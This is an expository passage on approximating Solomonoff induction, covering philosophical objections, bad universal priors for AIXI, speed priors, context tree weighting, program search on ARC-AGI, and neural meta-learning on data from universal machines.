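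An agent that must predict by a deadline needs a rule for when to stop revising its estimate. If it runs the search for 2^n steps before predicting bit n, the search and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, so Putnam's procedure yields a sequence that defeats it. The alternative is a stopping rule that no program can carry out, but then, as Sterkenburg observes, it means little to say that computable estimates bring the ideal within reach.

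### A gold standard

Solomonoff didn't regard any of this as fatal to the method. In 1997 he wrote that it could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction systems despite its incomputability. In his abstract for a 2009 paper, listed in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he wrote that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction".

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that if we can only ever use feasible approximations, it makes little difference whether the ideal is infeasible or incomputable. They give examples of other fields that approximate an infeasible ideal. Searching the whole tree of possible games would give perfect chess, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so chess programs search small parts of the tree and estimate the rest. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that way in 1997. Chemists use approximations such as the Hartree–Fock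 method because exact calculations in quantum electrodynamics are infeasible for almost any interesting system.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks. A full search of the game tree would end after a finite number of steps. Computers have completed it for endgames with few pieces, so one can check a chess program's moves in those endgames against perfect play. There is no general way to check how far an estimate is from Solomonoff's value. Rathmanner and Hutter themselves allow that useful approximations may be easier to find when a problem is infeasible rather than incomputable.

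Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that any computable predictor can be called an approximation of Solomonoff induction. One example is a silly method that always gives probability 0.9 to the next bit being different from the last. One can design a universal machine that runs this method if its input starts with a 0, and imitates other machines only if its input starts with a thousand 1s. If programs on that machine are limited to 1,000 bits, the bounded version of Solomonoff induction is the silly method. The same construction works for any computable predictor. The claim that machine learning is moving towards Solomonoff induction would then be true whatever methods the field had developed.

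Sterkenburg grants that for a fixed machine, larger bounds give better approximations in a clear sense, since the approximations approach the original definition as the bounds go to infinity. But the ideal's appeal was its reliability in every computable environment, which by Putnam's argument no computable approximation has, however large its bounds. The theory also provides no way to tell which approximation will do better at finite bounds.

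The proofs of convergence rest on dominance over all computable environments, which no computable predictor can have. A preference for simplicity does not tell us which computable predictor to use instead. Any probabilities can be converted into code lengths, so every computable predictor favours whatever is short in its own code. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that the data come from a process a program can capture. Sterkenburg says that the advice left over is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to think hard about which assumptions their method makes.

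### Green, grue and the choice of machine

Even ideal Solomonoff induction makes no definite predictions until someone picks a universal machine. Nelson Goodman posed a similar problem in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but if the next one is grue, it will be blue. "Green" seems simpler, yet someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart for blue would need a longer definition for "green". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) similarly distinguishes natural universal machines, on which "all zeros" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones", from "gruesome" ones, on which it has a longer program.

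Nobody has found a principled way to exclude the gruesome machines, though most people would like to. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a Kolmogorov complexity of 1 bit. They regard such machines as pathological, like a computer with one particular long number built into its hardware. They suggest calling a machine natural if a short program on an agreed reference machine can interpret it, but admit that choosing the most natural machine as the reference is circular. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine. He had universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that this process leaves unchanged, but none exists.

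The usual defence is that the choice of universal prior stops mattering as data accumulate. The invariance theorem implies that any two universal priors assign probability zero to the same events. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks towards zero. Neth accepts this for the sake of argument but notes that it gives no reason to expect a green emerald after any particular number of green ones.

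### When the predictor also acts

The defence works for predictors, which can correct a bad prior as data come in, but it fails for agents. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, weights all computable environments much as Solomonoff induction does and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. An agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would expose its mistake.

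Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turn this into a theorem. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call this zero-reward state hell. Their new prior puts weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture, where ε is a small number. The new prior still includes every computable environment, so it is as universal as the old one.

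While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no experience can change their relative weights. Suppose ε is 0.01 and rewards lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The threatening environment then keeps 99% of the weight, and deviating is worth at most 0.0099. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. In a prediction task that pays 1 for each correct bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because threats to later rewards don't affect it.

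The machines behind these priors look harmless. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine for ε = 0.01 can imitate the ordinary machine with 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than the ordinary machine and a description of the policy, and "do nothing" takes few bits to describe. A test that accepts machines with short interpreters would therefore probably accept this one. The 7-bit difference would add about that much to a pure predictor's total log loss, but it can deprive an agent of nearly all its reward.

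Another of their constructions makes AIXI indifferent between policies. For an agent with a lifetime of m steps, they define a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with the first m bits of each program before passing them to the environment. The agent's rewards, averaged over all programs, then don't depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than m bits.

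Forced exploration partly solves this problem. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploratory actions to AIXI, and its average performance approaches the best possible value whichever universal machine is used. To do this, it must sometimes take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The agent can also fall into a trap and still meet the guarantee, because once it is stuck, even the best possible value is low.

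### Neth's dilemma

For pure prediction, defenders of Solomonoff induction answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and the objection that it is incomputable by appealing to approximation. Neth shows that these two answers don't work together.

Convergence requires two priors to agree on which events have probability zero. Universal priors do, because they give every computable sequence a positive probability. A computable prior gives probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's procedure builds from it, but another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that, in such cases, at least one of the priors must assign a positive probability to polarisation, in which more shared evidence drives the two towards total disagreement.

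Laplace's rule and its patched version from the diagonal argument are an example. The patched predictor starts by giving a probability of 1/2 to the bits alternating forever, and this probability approaches 1 as the alternation continues. Laplace's rule gives the same outcome probability zero at every stage. After 20 alternating bits, Laplace's rule gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2, and the patched predictor gives it more than 99.9999%.

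Approximations can differ because they start from different machines or because they limit the search on the same machine differently, so agreeing on a natural machine would not remove all the differences. One could admit only approximations that agree on which events are impossible, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Guaranteeing convergence without ruling out any computable sequence therefore requires a predictor that cannot be computed.

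A referee of Neth's paper suggested that an agent's real probabilities might be Solomonoff's, and that the approximations are only tools for reporting them, as a pocket calculator reports a rounded value of π. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make the uncomputable prior the agent's own. The comparison with π also fails because no approximation to Solomonoff's predictions can guarantee a bound on its error the way a calculator can.

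The dilemma removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but it does not show that they usually disagree. If two computable mixtures both give the true environment positive weight, both converge to the true probabilities and hence to each other. They can keep disagreeing only if at least one of them gives the true environment no weight.

### How much the defence can save

Rathmanner and Hutter's best reply to the choice-of-machine problem is that real predictors don't start from nothing. The choice of machine matters mainly for short sequences, and the sequence is never short if we put all existing scientific knowledge before the data to be predicted. This would remove most of the arbitrary behaviour seen after only ten or twenty bits. It helps less with hypotheses that differ only about the future. Suppose a gruesome machine has a short program for "the known laws of physics until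 the end of 2030, and different ones afterwards". Records from before that date fit this hypothesis as well as they fit the ordinary laws, so adding more of them doesn't change the ratio of its weight to theirs. Only a limit on how gruesome the machine may be keeps that ratio small, which leads back to the unsolved problem of defining a natural machine.

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the unknown constants may make Solomonoff induction optimal only in the long run, and they describe the existing approximations as either infeasible or fairly crude and limited.

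A more modest defence survives all these arguments, including Putnam's and Neth's, because any Bayesian mixture still dominates the hypotheses on its own list. The patched version of Laplace's rule loses at most 1 bit more than the original on any data, and on the alternating sequence it saves about 1 bit at every step, so its total saving grows without limit. We can therefore define "better approximation" without referring to the uncomputable ideal. One predictor improves on another if it loses at most a few more bits on any data and saves an unlimited number on some data. By this standard, Sterkenburg's advice to "include as many hypotheses as possible" is provably sound, though it doesn't specify which hypotheses to add first.

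With a longer list of programs, the sequences that the predictor fails on also take longer to compute. A mixture over all programs that print each bit within a fixed time limit learns every sequence those programs produce, so any sequence it fails to learn must take longer than the limit to compute. An environment could still produce such a sequence, for instance if it contained a faster computer that simulated the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. A longer list also requires more computing time, since the predictor has to run every added program.

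## Approximating it by limiting the programs considered

The simplest way to get a finite list is to ignore every program longer than l bits and stop each remaining program after t steps. The result is an ordinary Bayesian mixture that a computer can evaluate exactly. There are 2^l programs of l bits and about as many shorter ones, so running them all takes on the order of 2^l × t steps. The table is based on 1,000 steps per program and a computer that carries out a billion steps per second.

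| Length limit l | 2^l | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 36,500 years |

A million such computers would cut the last row to 13 days, but another 20 bits would bring it back to 36,500 years. Sixty bits is only seven and a half characters of ordinary source code, and Legg's C program for printing 1s forever takes 224 bits.

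The regret bound still holds, but only for programs on the list. The time limit has to grow with the data, because a program needs at least one step for each bit it prints. A fixed limit of 1,000 steps would leave the list empty once the data reached 1,001 bits. The predictor runs for far longer than the time limit, so its own program is not on the list, which matters if the predictor is part of what it has to predict.

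Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running this method on the largest supercomputer available, with 50 years of stock prices as data. It finds nothing useful, because programs that reproduce the prices exactly are too rare. Fifty years contain about 12,500 trading days. By a rough calculation, even a model that got the market's direction right on 90% of them would need about 5,900 more bits to correct its errors, so the shortest exact program based on it would be roughly that long.

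One remedy is to list programs that output probabilities. A wrong prediction then increases the log loss rather than the program's length, so a short program that is right 90% of the time can stay on the list. Manfred notes that practical methods go further by discarding some of the data, for example by smoothing a curve or filtering out noise, and that such methods are hard to fit into a framework as general as Solomonoff induction.

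### Levin search

Separate limits on length and time waste most of the computation on programs that are both long and slow. Levin combined the two into one quantity. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that print x, of (length of p) + log2(running time of p).

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin complexity is computable, because a program that contains x verbatim gives an upper limit, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time fall below it.

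Levin search tries programs in order of this combined measure of length and running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes it as a series of phases. In phase i, every program of length L up to i runs for 2^(i − L) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps to print x gets only 512 in phase 19, but finishes in phase 20, when it gets 1,024. Phase i takes i × 2^i steps, so the first 20 phases together take about 40 million.

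Levin search takes far fewer steps than a search with separate limits on program length and running time. Suppose one useful program has 40 bits and runs for about a thousand steps, and another has 20 bits and runs for about a billion. To include both, the separate limits must be 40 bits and a billion steps per program, and the search takes about 10^21 steps in all. Levin search finds both in phase 50, after about 10^17 steps.

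Levin designed the search to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number, so it can stop as soon as an answer passes the check. Prediction has no such stopping point, because several programs may fit the data so far but disagree about the next bit.

### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, turns Levin search into a predictor. One can think of it as a series of coin tosses that first select a phase, with probability 2^(-i) for phase i, and then select a program. The prior of x is the probability that the selected program prints x within the time it gets in that phase. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, a program of L bits that takes t steps contributes 2^(-2L)/t. They also propose a variant in which it contributes 2^(-L)/t, or 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. For a 10-bit program that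 runs for 1,024 steps, the weight is 2^(-10) in the universal prior, 2^(-20) in the variant and about 2^(-30) in Schmidhuber's prior.

Both priors discount strings that are slow to compute. Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

A program's weight now falls as it runs, so the regret has no fixed limit, but it grows slowly. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Solomonoff induction's regret is at most 500 bits on the whole sequence, while the variant's is at most 500 + 2 log2(n) bits after n bits, or about 540 after a million bits and 560 after a billion. With Schmidhuber's prior, the limit after a million bits is about 1,040, plus a constant.

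The result extends to every environment that a program can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program's probabilities need only be right to within a constant factor. If the environment is deterministic, the number of errors each prior makes grows at most like log n. If it is random, the variant's expected excess loss is at most 2D + 2√(AD), where A is the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities and D grows like log n. For instance, with D = 50 and A = 100,000, the excess is at most about 4,600.

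Filan and colleagues could not prove a useful bound of this kind for Schmidhuber's prior, and suspected that none holds. In a random environment, a program's length includes the coin tosses it copies to its output. Schmidhuber's prior doubles that length, so its loss could exceed the ideal by up to one bit for every random bit.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program | about 2^(-2L)/t | 2^(-L)/t |
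| Errors on a deterministic polynomial-time sequence | of order log n | of order log n |
| Useful bound for random environments | none proved | yes, if polynomial-time |
| Time to compute, any string | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute along a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

The better guarantee requires much more computation. After k phases of the search, the programs not yet counted contribute at most 2^(-k) to Schmidhuber's prior, so about 40 phases, or some 10^14 steps, suffice for a 20-bit string. In the variant, long programs that run quickly can still contribute up to about 1/k. The same procedure therefore needs on the order of a million phases, and the last phase alone takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

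Neither prior can be approximated well in polynomial time. The proof uses Putnam's argument with a time limit. If a fast, good approximation existed, Putnam's procedure could use it to produce a polynomial-time sequence on which the predictor would be wrong at every step. But a predictor based on a good approximation should make only about log n errors on such a sequence, which is a contradiction.

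A predictor can run in polynomial time if someone fixes its limits in advance. Filan and colleagues contrast the speed priors with a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk, which limits how many bits of a program it reads and the running time. It learns every environment within those limits. But if the time limit is n², the guarantee does not cover an environment that needs n³ steps, whereas the speed prior variant covers both.

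One objection to speed priors is that the programs that describe nature may not be fast. Nobody knows how to simulate every system of n interacting quantum particles on an ordinary computer in time polynomial in n. If the program for the true laws of physics is short but slow, a speed prior may give more weight to a longer, faster program for false laws.

The penalty for slowness is only logarithmic, though. A program that needs 2^50 steps for each observation loses 50 bits of weight compared with one that needs a single step, and later observations can make up for that. Before 2016, the only known loss bounds for Schmidhuber's prior assumed that the data came from a similar prior. The newer bounds hold for each polynomial-time environment separately, so they don't depend on fast environments being more common.

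This reply fails if the program's running time doubles with every new bit. The penalty then grows by one bit per observation, as much as a predictor that guesses by coin toss loses. But a predictor with limited time could not run that program and would have to use a faster approximation. The objection therefore counts more against the speed prior as a belief about the world than as a way to divide up computing time.

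### Context tree weighting

Even the speed priors are far too slow for real data. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, replaces general programs with suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. One such tree might use three contexts: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 00, or the last two were 10. Each context is a leaf of the tree and has its own unknown probability that the next bit is 1. The method computes an exact average over all suffix trees up to a chosen depth D.

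Each node of the full tree stands for a context and counts the bits that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the node's own estimate for the next 1 is

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

This formula, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, is Laplace's rule with 1/2 added to each count instead of 1. Multiplying the successive estimates gives P_e(s), the probability that node s assigns to all the bits seen in its context. For example, if the first three bits are all 1s, their probability is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16.

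The weighted probability of node s then combines two possibilities, stopping at s or looking one bit further back:

P_w(s) = 1/2 × P_e(s) + 1/2 × P_w(0s) × P_w(1s).

Here 0s is the context s with a 0 before it, and 1s is s with a 1 before it. At depth D there is no further bit to look at, so P_w(s) = P_e(s). The value at the root, where the context is empty, is the mixture's probability for the whole string.

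The recursion works because the bits that follow 0s and those that follow 1s are separate sets of data. Multiplying the average over all subtrees on one side by the average on the other gives the average over every pair of subtrees, without listing the pairs. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 5 of depth at most 2 and 26 of depth at most 3. There are about 10^181 of depth at most 10, but each new bit changes only the 11 nodes along the current context.

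For example, suppose D is 1, the bit before the data is 0, and the data is 101010.

| Node | Zeros | Ones | P_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root (no context) | 3 | 3 | 5/1024 |
| Previous bit was 0 | 0 | 3 | 5/16 |
| Previous bit was 1 | 3 | 0 | 5/16 |

The product of the last two rows is 25/256, or 100/1024. The weighted probability at the root is half of 5/1024 plus half of 100/1024, which is 105/2048. This is a log loss of 4.3 bits for six bits of data. The tree that uses the previous bit now has 100/105 of the weight, or about 95%. That tree gives a probability of 7/8 that the next bit is a 1, the tree without context gives 1/2, and the mixture gives 6/7.

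On the first 100 bits of 010101..., where Laplace's rule lost 103 bits, this depth-1 mixture loses only 8.3 if it is given a 1 as the bit before the sequence. One of those bits comes from the larger tree's prior weight, and the other 7.3 come from learning the probabilities in its two contexts.

The method also keeps the preference for short descriptions. Describing a tree takes one bit for each node above depth D, to record whether the tree stops or branches there, and the recursion gives a tree described in k bits a prior weight of 2^−k. A tree with m leaves takes at most 2m − 1 bits to describe. Learning the probability at a leaf adds at most (1/2) log2(n) + 1 bits of regret, where n is the number of data bits predicted at that leaf. For a four-leaf tree and a million bits of data, the total regret is at most 47 bits, even compared with a predictor whose leaf probabilities were chosen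 after seeing the data.

This guarantee covers only suffix trees, and it does not help with the counting sequence that LZ78 also failed to compress. In the long run every block of a given length appears in that sequence equally often, so the last D bits don't help predict the next one, and context tree weighting eventually has a loss of about one bit for each bit it predicts, whatever D is. The method has still been fast enough to use inside an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW.

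### Guided program search

Other researchers have kept general programs and tried to search them more cleverly. A common test is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With so few examples, many rules fit, and preferring short programs is a natural way to choose among them. *MADIL* (2025) searches for such programs using the minimum description length principle, while CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), compresses each puzzle with a neural network trained on that puzzle alone.

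*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot as a minimalist experiment. AlexNot has no neural network. It uses evolutionary search to find the programs that best compress a puzzle, repeatedly altering candidate programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search. AlexNot keeps many programs and returns an approximate Bayesian distribution over answers, so it is closer to a mixture than a search for a single best program is.

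It solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. In the same 30 seconds, the brute-force search in the first table could test all programs of up to about 24 bits. ARC-AGI-2 is especially hard for such a search because its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the rest combine two or more rules. If two rules take 20 bits each, a blind search needs about 2^40 trials to find them together, compared with 2^21 if it could find them separately.

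Case and Danger compare this result with the top three scores in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which were 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize also lists a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times AlexNot's. The score comparison is loose, since the contest scores come from a private set of puzzles. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

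Accuracy has since risen far above these figures. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 contest and the winner reached 91.25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose language model, scores 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. AlexNot is therefore notable for its low cost rather than its accuracy.

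AlexNot's score also doesn't show how well a general preference for short programs works by itself. ARC's designers limit the hidden rules to a few concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting, and AlexNot's detectors look for patterns of this kind. Choosing these detectors is a practical form of choosing the universal machine, because Case and Danger decide beforehand which patterns should be easy to find.

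### A language model in place of the universal machine

A system can also learn from experience which programs to try first. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) starts from a guarantee that Levin and Solomonoff proved for universal search. If some program solves a problem in T steps and its description takes L bits, universal search needs at most about 2^L × T steps. Solomonoff pointed out that experience can reduce L, since the searcher can give short names to pieces of code that have been useful before. Reducing L from 60 bits to 20 lowers the limit on search steps by a factor of about a trillion.

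Achille and Soatto prove a similar guarantee for any probability distribution from which one can sample programs. The factor 2^L becomes 1/m(A), where m(A) is the probability the distribution gives program A, and a further constant accounts for the computation needed to run A. A language model can supply such a distribution. It does not have to write out a program first, because its chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer, can carry out the computation.

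They measure how hard it is to reach an answer by what they call proper time, which is the number of steps in a successful chain of thought divided by the chain's probability. Dividing by the probability keeps lucky guesses from making a problem look easy. Suppose a task requires finding an n-bit password by trial and error. A system that guesses the first k bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest needs only 2^(n − k) steps, but it succeeds with probability 2^(-k), so its proper time is still 2^n.

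Better compression therefore makes the search faster. Each bit a model saves in encoding a successful chain halves the proper time. If only one chain of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model generates) leads to the answer, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, the proper time is about 23 million steps. At 0.999 per token, it is about 2,700. The search takes fewer steps than this when many different chains succeed.

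The guarantee depends on how the system searches. Sampling one program at a time and running each to the end can take infinitely long on average, even if every program eventually stops, because a few improbable programs may run for an extremely long time. Levin tree search avoids this by keeping many partial chains open and extending the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. The number of states it visits before finding the answer is at most twice the proper time. Sampling also works if the system first divides each program's probability by its running time, as in Filan and colleagues' speed prior. A system that samples this way must therefore predict how long a line of reasoning will take as well as whether it will succeed.

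Achille and Soatto also prove that training can speed up the search by a factor of at most 2^K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the tasks. They conclude that learning helps most when this process is complex. This conflicts with Occam's razor less than it seems to, because even a process with a 100-bit description allows a speed-up of up to 2^100, enough to make an infeasible search easy. The theorem limits only how much training can speed up a universal search that would eventually have found the same regularities without training.

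In the published version, Achille and Soatto (2026) call the setting "admittedly narrow" because it requires a way to check or score answers. With a checker and unlimited computing power, a system they call a savant could solve every task by brute force without learning anything. They therefore propose measuring success per unit of computing time. Sequence prediction has no such checker, since the next bit is unknown until it arrives. A language model used this way inherits Levin search's guarantee for problems with checkable answers, but not Solomonoff induction's regret bound for predictions.

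## Approximating it by training neural networks

A bounded mixture has to rerun its whole list of programs for every new stream of data, whereas training a neural network does most of that work once, in advance. Computing a string's probability under the universal prior requires finding every program that prints it, but drawing a random string from the prior only requires filling a machine's input tape with coin tosses and running it. A network trained on enough of these strings can learn to make roughly the same predictions as the list of programs.

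### Memory-based meta-learning

Researchers call this procedure memory-based meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and the memory is whatever the network carries over from earlier symbols. A recurrent network keeps a set of numbers that it updates after each symbol, and the LSTM (long short-term memory) is a version that holds on to information for longer. A transformer, the design behind current language models, looks back at all the symbols within a window of fixed length. Training repeats four steps:

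1. Draw an environment at random from a prior.
2. Let the environment generate a sequence of n symbols.
3. Have the network predict each symbol from the ones before it, and add up the log loss.
4. Change the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) slightly to reduce that loss, then clear the memory and start again.

The training sequences aren't labeled with the environments that produced them. Suppose the prior picks one of two coins with equal probability, one that lands 1 nine times out of ten and one that is fair. Of all the training sequences, 70% start with a 1 and 53% start with two 1s. Among the sequences that start with a 1, the second bit is therefore also 1 in 53 out of 70 cases, or 75.7%, and the network's log loss on that bit is lowest if it predicts a 1 with that probability. The Bayesian mixture of the two coins gives the same probability, because a first 1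 raises the biased coin's weight from 1/2 to 9/14, and 9/14 × 0.9 + 5/14 × 0.5 ≈ 0.757.

The argument works for any prior. Over the whole training distribution, a sequence x turns up with exactly the probability ξ(x) that the Bayesian mixture gives it. The expected log loss of a predictor ρ is then

H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ),

where H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture over n symbols and D(ξ‖ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from it. The network can't affect the entropy, and the divergence is zero only if ρ makes the same predictions as ξ. The mixture is therefore the predictor with the lowest loss.

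After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the network still learns within each new sequence. The mixture's predictions depend on the symbols so far, and the network can reproduce this only through its memory. For the two coins, it has to count the 0s and 1s. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, in which a Google DeepMind group reviews mostly its own work, reports that Mikulik and colleagues tested this with LSTMs in 2020. The LSTMs matched the exact Bayesian predictor on new coin sequences, and their internal states corresponded to the predictor's running counts of heads and tails.

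The group later trained networks on flips of coins whose bias changes at hidden times. The networks nearly matched the exact algorithm and quickly dropped their old estimate of the bias after a change. Networks trained under one prior over when changes happen did worse on sequences drawn from another, as the exact algorithm does when its prior is wrong.

### Training on the output of a universal machine

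In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks this way on data from a universal machine. They generated the data by running random programs written in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions. Two move a pointer along a work tape, two raise or lower the number under it, two open and close loops, and one prints the number. Each program runs for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and prints at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. As the limits on program length, running time and output grow, the distribution of the output approaches the universal prior.

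Some programs stop printing early. Grau-Moya and colleagues pad the output of these programs with arbitrary symbols and leave the padding out of the loss, so the best possible predictor is the normalised universal prior. If they had padded with a special end symbol and counted it in the loss, the network would have learned the unnormalised prior, with the probability of programs that have stopped printing assigned to the end symbol.

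The experiments compared five network designs: plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack for storage, recurrent networks with a tape for storage, LSTMs and transformers. Each design came in three sizes, and the largest transformer had six layers. Every network trained on 64 million sequences from one of three sources.

| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result on new sequences of the same length |
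|---|---|---|
| Random suffix trees | Context tree weighting, which is exactly optimal here | The largest transformers and LSTMs match it or come close |
| 15 tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | The correct answers | Larger networks do better, and the largest transformer is best by a clear margin |
| Random BrainPhoque programs | An upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction | All the networks stay below the limit, and larger ones do better |

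The suffix trees provide the best evidence, because the exact mixture is known and the networks' predictions nearly match it, even on individual sequences. The result for BrainPhoque programs is harder to interpret. Grau-Moya and colleagues calculate an upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss from the program that printed each sequence, after removing instructions that have no effect. Each remaining instruction counts as log2(7), or 2.8 bits, so a program of 20 instructions gives a limit of 56 bits. Solomonoff induction would usually lose less, since many other programs print the same sequence. The networks' loss is below the limit, so the limit must be loose, because no predictor can have a lower average loss than the mixture that generates the data. The result therefore doesn't show how far the networks are from the ideal.

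Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training on random programs helps with the other two sources. The transformers showed a small gain in accuracy on the 15 tasks, while LSTMs transferred best to the suffix trees. The gain may have been small partly because only about 0.02% of random programs printed anything other than a regular pattern. Choosing each instruction with probabilities learned from the more interesting programs raised that share to 2.5%, but the group had not yet retrained the networks on the richer data when the paper appeared in January 2024.

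Favouring some programs only amounts to choosing a different universal machine, as with the biased coin in Sterkenburg's objection. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove this for any computable sampling probabilities, as long as every finite input has a positive probability and that probability shrinks to zero as the input gets longer.

### Random computation from random networks

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated the training data with randomly initialized LSTMs instead of a universal machine. The method starts with a store of sequences, half random noise and half a single character repeated. In each round, it creates a new LSTM with random parameters, feeds it some of the stored sequences and replaces them with its output. Over time, many sequences pass through several LSTMs. Computation can't add information to random noise, but it can make some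 parts of a sequence predictable from others, and a transformer can learn from that.

Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and then tested them, without further training, on real data including Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Random guessing takes 8 bits per character. For a stronger comparison, Bloem used a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding ones and learns from the same 512 characters of context. The transformers did substantially better than the Markov model on the real data, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones. On most of the artificial test data, the transformers did not beat the Markov model. In one unsolved test, every six random bits were followed by the same six in reverse, so a perfect predictor could encode the sequence in half a bit per character.

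Bloem then trained one of these transformers further on Wikipedia, and separately on the Linux source code. It reached about the same loss as a transformer trained from scratch, but about 1 million sequences sooner. The earlier training had used 20 million artificial sequences, so it would take about 20 such tasks to save as many sequences as that training used.

Bloem also tried the BrainPhoque generator, with its limits raised by factors of up to 250, but the random LSTMs produced more useful training data in similar computing time. Bloem suggests this may be because graphics processors speed up LSTMs, or because the patterns LSTMs produce are closer to those of natural language.

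A theorem connects the method to Solomonoff induction by showing that, under suitable assumptions, the distribution after n + 2 rounds dominates the output of a universal machine that stops after n steps. The proof relies on the random LSTM in each round happening to carry out exactly one step of the universal machine. Even if one in 32 random LSTMs did so, 1,000 steps would add 5,000 bits to the regret bound, while a sequence of 512 characters has only 4,096 bits. The theorem therefore can't explain the results on real text. Bloem concedes that calling the implemented method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

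### Learning the prior from a dataset

In these experiments, the researchers chose the prior when they built the generator. Language model developers start from a collection of documents, and nobody writes down the prior those documents came from. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes an ideal method for this situation.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction predicts a single stream. Joining documents into one stream would make their order part of the data. If they were sorted alphabetically, for example, programs that predicted the sorting would gain weight. Young's method instead starts with a hyperprior, which gives a weight to every universal machine. It treats the machines' universal priors as the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture and updates their weights after each document rather than each bit. Since the updates are multiplications, the order of the documents doesn't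 matter.

Young proves that every such mixture is the universal prior of a single machine, and that every universal prior is such a mixture. Ideal training on a dataset therefore amounts to replacing one universal machine with another that gives more weight to documents like those in the dataset. The usual regret bound applies to the whole dataset, so if the true source has a starting weight of 2^(-500), encoding a million documents takes at most 500 more bits than it would with the true source, or 0.0005 bits per document on average.

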